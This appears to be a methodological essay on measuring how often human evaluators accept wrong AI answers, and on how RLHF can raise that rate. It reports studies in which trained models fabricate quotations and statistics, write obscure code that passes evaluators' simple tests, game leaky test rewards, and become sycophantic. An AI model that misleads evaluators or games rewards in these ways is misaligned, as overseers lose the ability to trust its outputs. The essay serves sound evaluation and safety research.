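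Pairs of one correct and one wrong answer are more informative, but they measure only discrimination. In the signal detection model with equal-width curves, an evaluator who favors neither position picks the correct answer with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a d′ of 1.5, this is 86%. The formula doesn't include the approval threshold, so the result can't be used to estimate how many wrong answers the evaluator would accept when judging answers one at a time.

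Researchers could add a follow-up question about whether the chosen answer is correct. But that would give a rate for chosen answers only, and the wrong answers people choose are likely to be the more convincing ones. The simplest solution is to ask for a separate verdict on every answer.

A question with two options can yield both error rates, even though it can look like a comparison. Wen and colleagues showed evaluators two possible answers to a question about a story, along with the model's choice and its argument. Choosing the other option amounted to rejecting the model's answer, so the task measured both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. Someone guessing at random would accept about half of the wrong answers, which is a useful baseline for reading the results.

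### Hiding the model and showing each question once

When a study compares two models, evaluators who know which one wrote an answer may judge the model's reputation instead of the answer, so Wen and colleagues hid the source. But if users in practice will know that an answer comes from a trusted system, hiding the source removes something the study should measure. Cohen and colleagues similarly say that a report on a medical test must state what information the people interpreting the test had, whether or not the researchers withheld any.

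Wen and colleagues also made sure that no evaluator saw a question twice, because what people learn from judging one model's answer may help them judge the other's. This means different people judge the two models' answers to each question, so one model could by chance get more lenient evaluators. Random assignment guards against this, and so does giving every evaluator answers from both models, on different questions.

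### The number of wrong answers limits precision

If a study has n independent judgements of wrong answers and the false acceptance rate is p, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

When p is 50%, 125 judgements give a margin of about 9 percentage points either way, and 50 judgements give about 14. A margin of 5 points needs nearly 400. Adding correct answers doesn't narrow the margin, because they don't enter the calculation. Cohen and colleagues give a medical example in which researchers planned to recruit about 600 people to measure how well a scan detects growths in the bowel. The researchers expected 12% of them to have growths, so they calculated their margin of roughly 8 points from about 72 patients.

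Comparing two rates takes more judgements than estimating one. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false acceptance from 40% to 55%, with the usual 5% significance level. With p₁ and p₂ for the two rates and p̄ for their average, the number of judgements of wrong answers in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise from 40% to 55% takes about 173 judgements of wrong answers per group, or 346 in total. If 80% of the answers are correct, the study needs 1,730 judgements to include that many of wrong answers. Detecting a rise half as large, from 40% to 47.5%, takes about 686 judgements of wrong answers per group.

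A study with enough judgements to measure accuracy may have too few to measure false acceptance. Recchia and colleagues chose their sample of 192 people to test whether people with the model's help would be more accurate than the model alone. Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before talking to it. Each person saw only one question that the model had got wrong, so there were only about 96 judgements in each half for comparing false acceptance. With groups of that size, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more.

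Reading both arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall, but it did on the questions the model had got wrong (p < 0.001). The researchers call the second analysis exploratory. Cohen and colleagues warn that analyses chosen after seeing the data carry a high risk of spurious findings, so a new study should test the result, with false acceptance as its main outcome from the start.

### Repeated judgements

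The formulas above assume that judgements are independent, which they rarely are. A lenient evaluator tends to accept many wrong answers, so ten verdicts from one person provide less evidence about evaluators in general than one verdict from each of ten people. Similarly, nearly everyone may accept a very convincing wrong answer, so ten verdicts on it provide little evidence about other wrong answers.

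The usual allowance is a "design effect", the factor by which dependence increases the number of judgements needed. If each evaluator judges m wrong answers and k evaluators judge each wrong answer, then approximately

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r₁ + (k − 1) × r₂

Here r₁ is the correlation between one person's verdicts on different wrong answers, and r₂ is the correlation between different people's verdicts on the same wrong answer. Dividing the number of judgements by the design effect gives the number of independent judgements that would be equally informative.

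Suppose r₁ is 0.1, each evaluator judges eight wrong answers, and no answer goes to more than one evaluator. The design effect is then 1.7, which increases the required judgements per group from 173 to about 294. That takes 37 evaluators per group.

The correlation between people judging the same answer can be much higher. The 0.63 between Wen and colleagues' evaluators arose partly because some programs were correct and others weren't. Removing the part that runs through the gold label, with the standard formula for partial correlation, leaves about 0.5. That is only a rough guide to r₂, since it pools correct and wrong programs and comes from one task, but it suggests that extra verdicts on the same answer may add little. With an r₂ of 0.5, and ignoring differences between people, 150 judgements at a true rate of 50% give these margins:

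| How researchers collect the judgements | Equivalent independent judgements | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 150 wrong answers, one evaluator each | 150 | ±8 points |
| 50 wrong answers, three evaluators each | 75 | ±11 points |

So it is usually better to spend extra judgements on new wrong answers than on more opinions about the old ones.

The analysis must make the same allowance. A simple method is to calculate a rate for each person and use those rates, rather than individual verdicts, as the data points. Wen and colleagues did this when they used a paired t-test to compare each evaluator's error rates on the two models. Pairing also removes the effect of any steady leniency, because that leniency affects a person's results for both models. But the method does not account for several verdicts on the same answer.

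A mixed-effects logistic regression can account for differences among both evaluators and questions, but it needs plenty of data. Recchia and colleagues planned models of this kind, but some failed to converge and others produced unreliable fits, so they also reported simpler models without the terms for evaluators and questions. The simpler models treat repeated judgements as independent, which can make results look more certain than they are. Researchers can also recalculate the rates many times on random resamples of whole evaluators and whole questions, and use the variation in the results as the margin of error.

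### How bad gold labels distort the rates

Collecting more judgements doesn't remove errors in the gold labels. Suppose a model produces 1,000 answers, of which 800 are correct and 200 are wrong. Evaluators have a true false acceptance rate of 10% and a true false rejection rate of 10%. Now suppose that 5% of the labels are flipped at random, which affects 40 correct answers and 10 wrong ones:

| Gold label | Really correct | Really wrong | Total | Approved | Rejected |
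|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 760 | 10 | 770 | 685 | 85 |
| Wrong | 40 | 190 | 230 | 55 | 175 |

The measured false acceptance rate is 55 of 230, or about 24%, more than twice the true rate. The measured false rejection rate is 85 of 770, or about 11%, close to the true rate. Labelling errors distort the false acceptance rate more because the mislabelled correct answers fall in the smaller row, where they make up 17% of the total. Evaluators rightly approve 90% of them, so 36 of the 55 apparent false acceptances are approvals of correct answers.

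The distortion grows as the model improves. If 95% of its answers are correct and everything else stays the same, half the answers labelled wrong are really correct, and the measured false acceptance rate is 50%. If half its answers are correct, both measured rates are 14%.

Sampling equal numbers of answers labelled "correct" and "wrong" makes the estimates more precise, but it doesn't fix labelling errors. If researchers draw 100 answers from each row of the table, about 17 of the 100 labelled wrong will still be correct, and the measured false acceptance rate will still be about 24%.

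Random label errors also make differences look smaller. With these labels, a true rise in false acceptance from 40% to 55% would appear as a rise of about 12 points instead of 15, if false rejection stayed the same.

Real label errors are unlikely to be random, and they can also hide false acceptances. If a persuasive wrong answer fools both the evaluators and the people who make the gold labels, the study counts the evaluators' approval as correct and underestimates the false acceptance rate.

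The remedy starts with rechecking every accepted answer labelled "wrong". In the example, rechecking those 55 answers would relabel 36 of them as correct and lower the measured false acceptance rate to 9.8%. But rechecking only these answers can never raise that rate, so researchers also need to recheck a sample of the rest. It makes sense to sample heavily from the rejected answers labelled "correct", since 9 of those 85 are really wrong. The evaluator and the label agree on the remaining 860 answers, which contain only five label errors, but researchers would find those errors only by rechecking some of these answers too.

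Each label error found in a sample then counts for all the answers that the sample represents. If researchers recheck one in ten of the remaining answers, for example, each error found there counts as about ten. The people rechecking should get all the answers in random order, without the original labels or the evaluators' verdicts. Knowing that they are reviewing only disputed answers may affect their decisions.

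### A filled-in reporting table

The table below reports an invented study in which 20 evaluators each judged 8 wrong answers and 12 correct ones. No answer went to more than one evaluator. The last column gives the closest item in the STARD checklist.

| What to report | Result | STARD item |
|---|---|---|
| Source of gold labels | Majority of three readers with no time limit, after rechecking | 10b, 11 |
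| Wrong answers | 64 accepted, 96 rejected | 23 |
| Correct answers | 204 approved, 36 rejected | 23 |
| False acceptance rate (95% interval) | 40% (31% to 50%) | 24 |
| False rejection rate (95% interval) | 15% (10% to 23%) | 24 |
| Share of correct answers | 60%, set by the researchers and not disclosed to evaluators | Follows from 23 |
| d′ and c | 1.28 and −0.39 | None |
| Treatment of "not sure" | Counts as rejection: 12 of the wrong answers and 18 of the correct ones | 12a, 15 |
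| Wrong answers accepted per evaluator, out of 8 | 0 to 7; middle half of evaluators 2 to 4 | 17 |
| Correct answers rejected per evaluator, out of 12 | 0 to 6; middle half of evaluators 0 to 3 | 17 |

The four counts matter most because readers can use them to calculate every other rate and check the researchers' arithmetic. The intervals come from Wilson's method, which works better than the simple margin when a rate is near 0% or 100%. They allow for repeated judgements by the same person, with an r₁ of 0.1. Treating all the judgements as independent would have made the intervals too narrow, at 33% to 48% for false acceptance and 11% to 20% for false rejection.

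The values of d′ and c include the small correction to the counts that keeps z finite. Researchers should apply it to every group they compare, even if only one has a rate of 0% or 100%. Otherwise, part of the difference between the groups could come from the correction.

The treatment of "not sure" verdicts can change the results considerably. Counting them as approvals would give a false acceptance rate of 47.5% and a false rejection rate of 7.5%. Cohen and colleagues describe a "worst-case" rule that counts every undecided result as a mistake, which gives 47.5% and 15%, and a "best-case" rule that counts every one as correct, which gives 40% and 7.5%. Recchia and colleagues effectively used the worst-case rule, because a participant's judgment counted as right only if it gave the correct answer a probability above 50%. Cohen and colleagues report that up to 40% of results from some medical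 tests are indeterminate, so researchers should report the number of undecided verdicts whichever rule they use. They should also choose the rule before collecting the data.

Readers should compare the spread across evaluators with the spread expected by chance. If every evaluator had the same 40% false acceptance rate, the number of wrong answers accepted out of eight would still vary, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. In the invented study it is 1.8, so evaluators do differ, but by less than the range from 0 to 7 suggests. A study comparing two models should also report how many evaluators changed in the same direction. Wen and colleagues reported that 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators made more errors on the trained model's answers in their three set-ups, although those figures combine both kinds of error.

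STARD doesn't include d′ or c, and it covers differences between readers only if the researchers have analysed them. All three belong here because the study tests human judgement. But STARD also includes items that the table doesn't, such as the reasoning behind the sample size, the study's hypotheses, how the researchers selected the cases, and a diagram showing how many cases dropped out at each stage.

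*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025), a newer version of the checklist, presents 18 new or modified items for diagnostic tests that rely on AI. These items treat the AI as the test, so they fit studies of automated judges better than studies of human evaluators, where the AI supplies the cases to be judged.

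Publishing a checklist doesn't ensure that researchers follow it. Bossuyt and colleagues report that after the first version of the STARD checklist appeared in 2003, studies of medical tests included only 1.4 more of its items on average. Cohen and colleagues cite a review which found that 88% of 126 such studies in leading journals from 2010 did not state a clear hypothesis.

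## How training for approval can raise false acceptance

A false acceptance rate depends on both the evaluator and the answers being judged. If the answers change, the rate can change even though the evaluator judges exactly as before.

This is easy to see with automated judges, because researchers can test one unchanged judge on answers from many sources. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and then judge solutions from all 15. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, and 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong solution.

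Training for approval also changes the answers. The false acceptance rate can therefore rise during training even if the evaluators' standards never slip.

### Three ways for approval to rise

With s as the share of correct answers,

approval rate = s × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − s) × false acceptance rate

Approval can rise because the model gives more correct answers, because evaluators reject fewer of the correct ones, or because they accept more of the wrong ones. (More correct answers help only if evaluators approve correct answers more often than wrong ones.)

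If 50% of a model's answers are correct, and evaluators have a false rejection rate of 20% and a false acceptance rate of 40%, the model's approval rate is 60%. Approval would rise to 70% if the share of correct answers rose to 75%, if false rejection fell to zero, or if false acceptance rose to 60%. A reward based on approval would be the same in all three cases.

More than one of these changes can happen at once. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, 40% are plainly wrong and 10% are persuasively wrong. If developers showed each answer to one evaluator, kept the approved answers and trained the model to reproduce them in the same proportions, each kind's new share would be its old share multiplied by its approval rate, rescaled so that the shares add up to 100%.

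| Kind of answer | Share before | Evaluators approve | Share × approval | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 80% | 40% | 67.8% |
| Plainly wrong | 40% | 30% | 12% | 20.3% |
| Persuasively wrong | 10% | 70% | 7% | 11.9% |
| Total | 100% | | 59% | 100% |

The evaluators then judge the new mix by the same standards:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 59% | 68.6% |
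| Evaluator accuracy | 71% | 72% |
| False rejection rate | 20% | 20% |
| False acceptance rate | 38% | 44.7% |
| Share of approvals that are wrong | 32% | 21% |

False acceptance rose, even though accuracy also rose slightly, because the share of wrong answers that were persuasive grew from 20% to 37%. No individual wrong answer became more persuasive.

Out of 1,000 answers, evaluators approve 144 wrong ones after the change, compared with 190 before, because there are fewer wrong answers to approve. A higher false acceptance rate therefore does not prove that training made users worse off, but it does mean that evaluators catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

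When answers are weighted by their approval rates, false acceptance rises whenever some wrong answers are more convincing than others. The increase equals the variance of the approval rates among wrong answers divided by their average. Here that is 0.0256 / 0.38, or 6.7 percentage points.

Repeating the step strengthens the pattern. After five rounds, 90% of the answers are correct and the evaluators' accuracy is 75%, but they accept 68% of the wrong answers.

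This illustration does not represent any real training run. RLHF uses a reward model and can produce kinds of answers that the original model never gave.

### When more correct answers stop coming

In the example, training increases the share of correct answers because evaluators approve them more often than wrong ones. Two papers on automated checkers state this condition precisely for a training method that compares each answer's score with the scores of a group of answers to the same question. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models answers as either right or wrong. In its model, the share of wrong answers shrinks if Youden's J (the approval rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones) is positive, and grows if J is negative. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains that J matters because subtracting the group's average score cancels the false acceptance rate and leaves a signal proportional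 to J.

When there is more than one kind of wrong answer, a positive J at the start, or even an early rise in correctness, doesn't guarantee that further training for approval will help. If evaluators in the invented example instead approved 90% of the persuasive errors, J would start at 0.38, and the share of correct answers would climb to 75% after three rounds. But evaluators would approve persuasive errors more often than correct answers, so the share of those errors would keep growing. By the fourteenth round, fewer than half of the answers would be correct.

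### Two explanations for the same rise

Suppose a study finds that false acceptance went from 38% to 44.7% after training. The model may have learned to make wrong answers convincing. Or its obvious errors may have become rarer, leaving a larger proportion that were always hard to spot. Either change can produce the same total:

| | Before | Obvious errors become rarer | Plain errors become more convincing |
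|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive errors, as a share of wrong answers | 20% | 37% | 20% |
| Evaluators accept plain errors | 30% | 30% | 38.4% |
| Evaluators accept persuasive errors | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| False acceptance rate | 38% | 44.7% | 44.7% |

A model that has learned to persuade may do so on questions it used to answer correctly, or with new evaluators. If training has only removed the model's obvious errors, the remaining ones are no more dangerous than before, though evaluators will still miss a larger share of the errors they see.

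Wen and colleagues, who measured a rise in false acceptance after RLHF, describe examples that fit each explanation. Their original story model sometimes began by defending one option and ended up defending the other, which made the error easy to spot. The trained model did this less, so training may have removed an obvious flaw. One of the programming examples fits the other explanation better. The trained model's program was tangled and passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, yet it passed every test that its evaluator wrote. The original model's program for the same problem was also wrong, but less so by that measure. It passed 58.3% of the full set, and its clear layout made the mistake easy to find. A single program can't show which explanation accounts for most of the rise, so researchers need to compare many answers.

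### Comparisons that help tell them apart

A trained model may fail on different questions from the original model, perhaps only the hard ones. Wen and colleagues therefore calculated false acceptance only on questions that both models got wrong.

This controls for which questions the models get wrong, but the models can still give different wrong answers to the same question. If every question in the invented example had the same mix of possible answers, the false acceptance rate on questions both models got wrong would still rise from 38% to 44.7%, even though no error had become more convincing.

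Wen and colleagues' story questions allow a closer comparison between models than their programming tasks do. Each story question has only two options, so two models that both answered wrong chose the same option and differed only in their arguments, whereas two wrong programs can contain entirely different mistakes. Even on the story questions, a better argument could reflect either new persuasive skill or fewer contradictions that give away the error.

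The restriction also shrinks the sample. If the original model is wrong on 50% of questions and the trained model on 32%, and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on only 16%, or 40 questions out of 250.

**Errors matched by type or difficulty.** Researchers can instead sort the wrong answers by kind and compare acceptance within each kind. They can then apply the new acceptance rates to the original mix of errors to get an adjusted overall rate. In the table above, this rate would be 38% if obvious errors had merely become rarer, and 44.7% if plain errors had become more convincing.

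How well the adjustment works depends on the categories. Matching on question difficulty may not be enough. Zhou and colleagues found that judges rejected more correct solutions on harder problems, but did not consistently accept more or fewer wrong ones. The type of error seems more relevant. Stronger models made fewer surface-level errors, such as self-contradictions, and their wrong solutions tended to follow consistently from an early mistake.

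But the categories should describe the mistake, not how it is presented. If researchers match answers on how convincing they look, they remove the effect they want to measure. Broad categories cause the opposite problem, because a trained model's errors could be subtler than the original model's within the same category. Zhou and colleagues also used an AI model to identify surface-level errors. Their strong and weak models differ in much more than how obvious their errors are, so their results show that the source of the answers matters, but not which part of a model's training made the difference.

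As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained versions of their models with true correctness (the gold label) as the reward, then had people judge answers to 160 of the original 250 questions. False acceptance rose much less than it did after training for approval. This is good evidence that the kind of reward matters, and that additional training on the task does not by itself explain the rise seen after training for approval.

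A gap between the model trained for approval and the one trained for true correctness does not show how the approval reward had its effect. The gap would appear if the reward taught the model new ways to persuade, but also if it only increased the share of wrong answers that are convincing. The second is possible because an approval reward favours convincing wrong answers, whereas a correctness reward gives all wrong answers the same score.

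The story control's reward depended only on the option it chose, so its explanations remained unconvincing. They led evaluators to choose "not sure", which counted as rejection. Some of the difference may therefore come from the control's poor explanations rather than from unusually deceptive ones by the model trained for approval.

**Repeated samples from the original model.** If the convincing errors existed before training, sampling the original model many times should produce some of them. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, sampled original models this way, using automated tests in place of human evaluators. Zhang trained three small models to write programs, rewarding them for passing about three tests per task. A larger set of about 105 tests per task exposed many of the wrong programs that had earned the reward.

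Zhang picked 11 tasks where particular wrong outputs repeatedly earned the reward. Zhang then sampled the untrained models on these tasks and kept the programs that passed the weak tests but failed the stronger ones. On 9 of the 11 tasks, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among these programs as after training. Zhang concludes that training selected errors the models already made. The reward could do this because, in 12% to 14% of the groups where any program passed the weak tests, all the passing programs failed the stronger ones, so the reward favoured only wrong programs.

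In Zhang's main experiment, the share of rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests barely changed during training (14.5% in the first quarter, 15.2% in the last). This is the share of approvals that are wrong, which can fall while false acceptance rises, as it did in the invented example, so it doesn't show that false acceptance held steady. The stronger tests were also imperfect gold labels. After an audit, Zhang confirmed that only 48% of the apparent errors in that experiment were wrong code.

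The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, and a persuasive argument can't change the result of a fixed test. Longer training for human approval could work differently. Repeating the experiment with human evaluators would require many samples per question, and even then, failing to find a convincing error would prove little. If 64 samples contain none, the original model could still produce one up to about 4.6% of the time, which is often enough for training to amplify.

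### A formal account of sycophancy

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a mathematical account of a related problem. It defines sycophancy as agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. In one of its examples, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and adds that they think it can.

Their account assumes a reward model fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers, with unlimited data and no restriction on what scores it can assign. Training then finds the exact best trade-off between a high reward and staying close to the original model. Under these assumptions, for each question,

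new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

where β is the strength of the training and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the same kind of reweighting as in the invented example, with e^(β × reward) in place of the approval rate.

For any behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, the change in its frequency is

p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is how often the original model shows the behaviour, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of answers with and without it. When the behaviour is answering correctly, the invented example has p = 0.5, m₁ = 0.8, m₀ = 0.38 and Z = 0.59. The formula gives 0.178, which is the rise in the share of correct answers from 50% to 67.8%.

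Training increases agreement with a false belief exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average weight than corrections. Under weak training, this happens when agreeing answers have the higher average reward. Strong training gives more influence to rare answers with very high rewards, so it can reduce agreement even when agreeing answers have the higher average reward. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10% score 5. Agreeing answers have the higher average score, so weak training increases agreement, but strong training reduces it by favouring the few corrections that score 5.

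The account then traces the reward back to people's choices. If those choices fit the standard model of paired comparisons, the reward favours agreement on average exactly when the average log-odds of people choosing an agreeing answer over a correction are positive. Choosing agreement in most pairs isn't enough. If 90% of agreeing answers beat the corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% win only 1% of the time, people choose agreement in 54% of pairs. Yet the average reward still favours correction, because the log-odds for that 10% are so strongly negative.

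Shapira and colleagues checked how often real reward models favour agreement. For each question with a misleading hint, they generated 64 answers with instructions to agree with the user and 64 with instructions to correct the user. Publicly available reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. This supports the claim that rewarding agreement makes answers more sycophantic. It is weaker evidence that human preferences lead reward models to favour agreement, since the experiment didn't measure the preferences of the people behind the reward models.

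The formal account doesn't show which of the two explanations for a rise in false acceptance is correct, because it assumes one of them. It multiplies each answer's original probability, so an answer that starts at zero stays at zero. It therefore treats training as selection among answers the model could already give, and doesn't cover a model that develops a new way to persuade.

Sycophancy also differs from false acceptance. Sycophancy is a property of the model's answers and requires a user with a false belief, while false acceptance also depends on an evaluator's verdict and can happen when nobody has expressed a belief, as with the question about the Belphins. If a model became more sycophantic but evaluators rejected every sycophantic answer, false acceptance would stay low. A model can also stop agreeing with users and still mislead evaluators with fabricated evidence.

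Sycophancy and false acceptance overlap most when the evaluator shares the user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that feedback makes models more sycophantic when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers, because that person will tend to favour a reply that matches their own mistake. They did not test this, but a study could do so by randomly assigning answers either to the person who asked the question or to someone else, and comparing the two groups' false acceptance rates.

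Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. The change is a penalty for agreeing with a false belief, and using it requires a reliable way to detect agreement during training. An equivalent penalty for wrong answers that are convincing would require gold labels, which developers using RLHF usually don't have.

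## What an experiment on RLHF found, and the dispute over it

The main evidence that RLHF can raise people's false acceptance rate comes from an experiment by Wen and colleagues, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. Evaluators' false acceptance rate was 18 to 24 percentage points higher for answers from models after RLHF than for answers from the same models before it. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran part of the training and concluded that faults in the set-up had probably inflated the effect.

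### How the experiment worked

The experiment used the story questions and programming problems described earlier. Each story question offered the correct option and the most popular wrong one, and the programming problems came from the APPS collection. Each task had its own model with about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Wen and colleagues first trained the models on 531 example answers with arguments for the story task and 2,148 example programs for the programming task. They then trained these original models further, with a different reward in each of three set-ups. The task-specific reward came from a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on answers and arguments about stories. The general reward came from one that imitated the choices of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two chatbots' answers.

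For programming, the researchers didn't have enough human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests for its problem. This rule imitated the evaluators' simple tests, and its correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between evaluators. But the training didn't use human verdicts directly, so it only simulates RLHF.

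The 35 evaluators who judged the story answers could read the story and had three minutes per answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs and had ten minutes for each. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that both the original model and the trained model got wrong.

### Results

| Reward | False acceptance rate, before and after | Overall error, before and after | Change in approval rate |
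|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific (stories) | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| General (stories) | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Two simplest tests (programs) | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

After the story models were trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than chance. The models were correct on about half of the questions, so the rates of accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones must have added up to roughly 117%. Evaluators were therefore approving wrong answers more often than correct ones.

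The false acceptance rates come from fairly few answers, because both models were wrong on about 100 of the 250 questions that Wen and colleagues sampled per dataset. Assuming one independent verdict per answer, the 95% margin of error on each rise is about 13 points either way, so the rise for the general reward could be from 10 to 37 points. All three intervals exclude zero, but repeated verdicts from the same ten people could make the programming interval considerably wider.

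The story comparisons also show roughly how much the rate depends on the sample. Both started from the same original model, but evaluators accepted 41.0% of its wrong answers in one and 46.7% in the other. The questions differed between comparisons because the two trained models failed on different ones.

Wen and colleagues' paired t-tests gave p-values of 0.003 for both story set-ups and 0.049 for programming. These results make it unlikely that a few gullible evaluators caused the rise in overall error, but the tests don't cover false acceptance separately.

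Evaluators seem to have put more effort into judging the trained model's programs than the original's, so a lack of effort probably doesn't explain why they did worse. They spent 558 seconds on average on the trained model's programs, compared with 540 on the original's, and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. The evidence for stories is weaker because evaluators used the full three minutes for both models, so the time they spent couldn't show whether one model's answers needed more checking.

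### The missing false rejection rate

With the general reward, false acceptance rose by 23.5 points and overall error by only 7.4. Part of the gap arises because about half of the answers were wrong, so the rise in false acceptance would by itself add about 12 points to overall error. The rest depends on how false rejection changed.

Wen and colleagues report correctness, approval, overall error and false acceptance for each model, but not false rejection. Readers can't calculate false rejection by subtracting false acceptance from overall error, because false acceptance covers only questions that both models got wrong, while the other three measures cover all questions.

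Those three measures do show how the number of false rejections changed. The approved answers are the correct ones, minus those that evaluators wrongly rejected, plus the wrong ones they accepted. The errors are the wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted answers together. In percentage points of all answers, therefore:

change in wrong answers accepted = ½ × (change in approval + change in error − change in correctness)

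change in correct answers rejected = ½ × (change in error − change in approval + change in correctness)

For the general reward, Wen and colleagues report that correctness fell by 1.8 points. For the other two rewards, they say only that it barely increased, so the table assumes no change:

| Reward | Change in correctness | Wrong answers accepted, as a share of all answers | Correct answers rejected, as a share of all answers |
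|---|---|---|---|
| General | −1.8 | +9.3 points | −1.9 points |
| Task-specific | 0 (assumed) | +10.8 points | +4.8 points |
| Two simplest tests | 0 (assumed) | +14.4 points | About 0 |

With the general reward, overall error rose by 7.4 points, because a small fall in false rejections only partly offset the rise in false acceptances. The share of correct answers fell from about 52% to 50%, according to Chandna and colleagues. Those shares imply that the false acceptance rate across all wrong answers rose by 16 to 19 points, depending on how evaluators' original mistakes were divided between false acceptances and false rejections. The rise was 23.5 points when counting only questions that both models got wrong.

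By the same calculation, the false rejection rate fell by between 1 and 4 points. If evaluators had only lowered their approval threshold, it should have fallen by about 14 points (assuming they initially accepted 47% of all wrong answers). So they also became worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. In the earlier experiment, by contrast, explanations made automated judges more lenient but barely changed their average ability to tell the two apart.

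The task-specific reward probably made evaluators reject more correct answers as well as accept more wrong ones. Correctness would have had to fall by 9.6 points to keep false rejections from rising. These calculations use published averages and have no margins of error. Counting false rejections in the original data would be better.

### How the wrong answers persuaded people

Both story models made up evidence, but evaluators often dismissed the original model's inventions as irrelevant or nonsensical. One question asked what redirecting funds to open-access journals would do, and both models wrongly answered that it would bring publishers more money. The original model argued this in general terms, while the trained model presented what looked like quotations from economic studies, including an estimated gain of $1.7 billion a year for the UK economy. The evaluator approved the trained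 model's answer because of the statistics. Even if genuine, those figures would not have supported the answer, because the economy can gain without publishers earning more.

Wen and colleagues also found that the trained model's faulty reasoning was subtler. They based their findings about the arguments on examples and evaluators' comments, which don't show how much each feature contributed to the rise.

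In programming, the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the original model's typically failed the first. On one problem, about a driver's winter tyres, the original model's program failed the evaluator's first test and passed 34.2% of the full test set. The trained model's program passed three of the evaluator's tests, including the one the original had failed, and 44.7% of the full set.

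The trained program in this example was misleading but also somewhat less wrong. The gold label is "wrong" whether a program fails one test or all of them, so false acceptance can rise when wrong programs get closer to being right. But the tangled program described earlier passed fewer of the full tests than the original, and its evaluator still accepted it, so this can't be the whole explanation.

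The trained model's incorrect programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, which made them harder to read. They were less likely to contain the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Evaluators then had to rely on tests, and the model had been trained to pass simple ones.

The control models trained on true correctness became more correct, but approval of their answers rose only slightly or fell. Wen and colleagues take the gain in correctness as a sign that their training code worked. The gain can't show that the reward models worked, because the controls didn't use them.

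### What the models could not see

Chandna and colleagues planned to build on the experiment and began by repeating the training with the general reward. As in the original, the reward rose while correctness fell slightly. But their trained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of the questions. The model that Wen and colleagues released already answered B 88.5% of the time.

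A possible reason is that the code shortened the stories during training. They averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the code cut off the model's input at 482. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions. It classified about 89% of those in the training set and 86% of those in the validation set as insufficient. No person checked these classifications, and a model can sometimes guess the right option from partial information. Still, most of the questions would have been hard to answer with about nine-tenths of a typical story missing.

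The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story, so it couldn't check a quotation or a claim about the plot. It could still give higher scores to arguments that sounded convincing. The task-specific reward model was also trained on examples without the story.

This is a serious difference from ordinary human feedback. An evaluator with three minutes can miss a false quotation but can also catch it by looking it up in the story, which a reward model without the story cannot do. During training, the answering model therefore had little chance of earning more reward by choosing the right option, and a good chance of earning more by arguing better.

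The programming set-up had a milder version of the problem. The training code cut off about 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit could have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. They did not rerun the programming experiment, but they don't expect these faults to explain most of its effect.

### The rerun with full stories

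Chandna and colleagues then gave both the answering model and the reward model the full stories. Llama 2, the model in the original experiment, can't take in more than 4,096 tokens, so they switched to Llama 3.1. They also changed the prompts so that the answering model had to reason before choosing an option, instead of choosing first and arguing for its choice afterwards. The new prompts also described a system that marked which quotations really appeared in the story.

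With these changes, correctness rose from 49% to 72% during training. To find out how much the full stories mattered, the researchers ran another version that kept the new model and prompts but brought back the shortened stories for the answering model and removed the story from the reward model's input. Together, the runs leave one combination untested:

| Model and prompts | Stories | What happened in training |
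|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original prompts | Shortened or missing | Reward rose and correctness fell slightly |
| Llama 3.1, new prompts | Shortened or missing | Correctness stayed close to chance, without the original pattern of rising reward and falling correctness |
| Llama 3.1, new prompts | Full | Correctness rose from 49% to 72% |
| Llama 2, original prompts | Full | Not tested |

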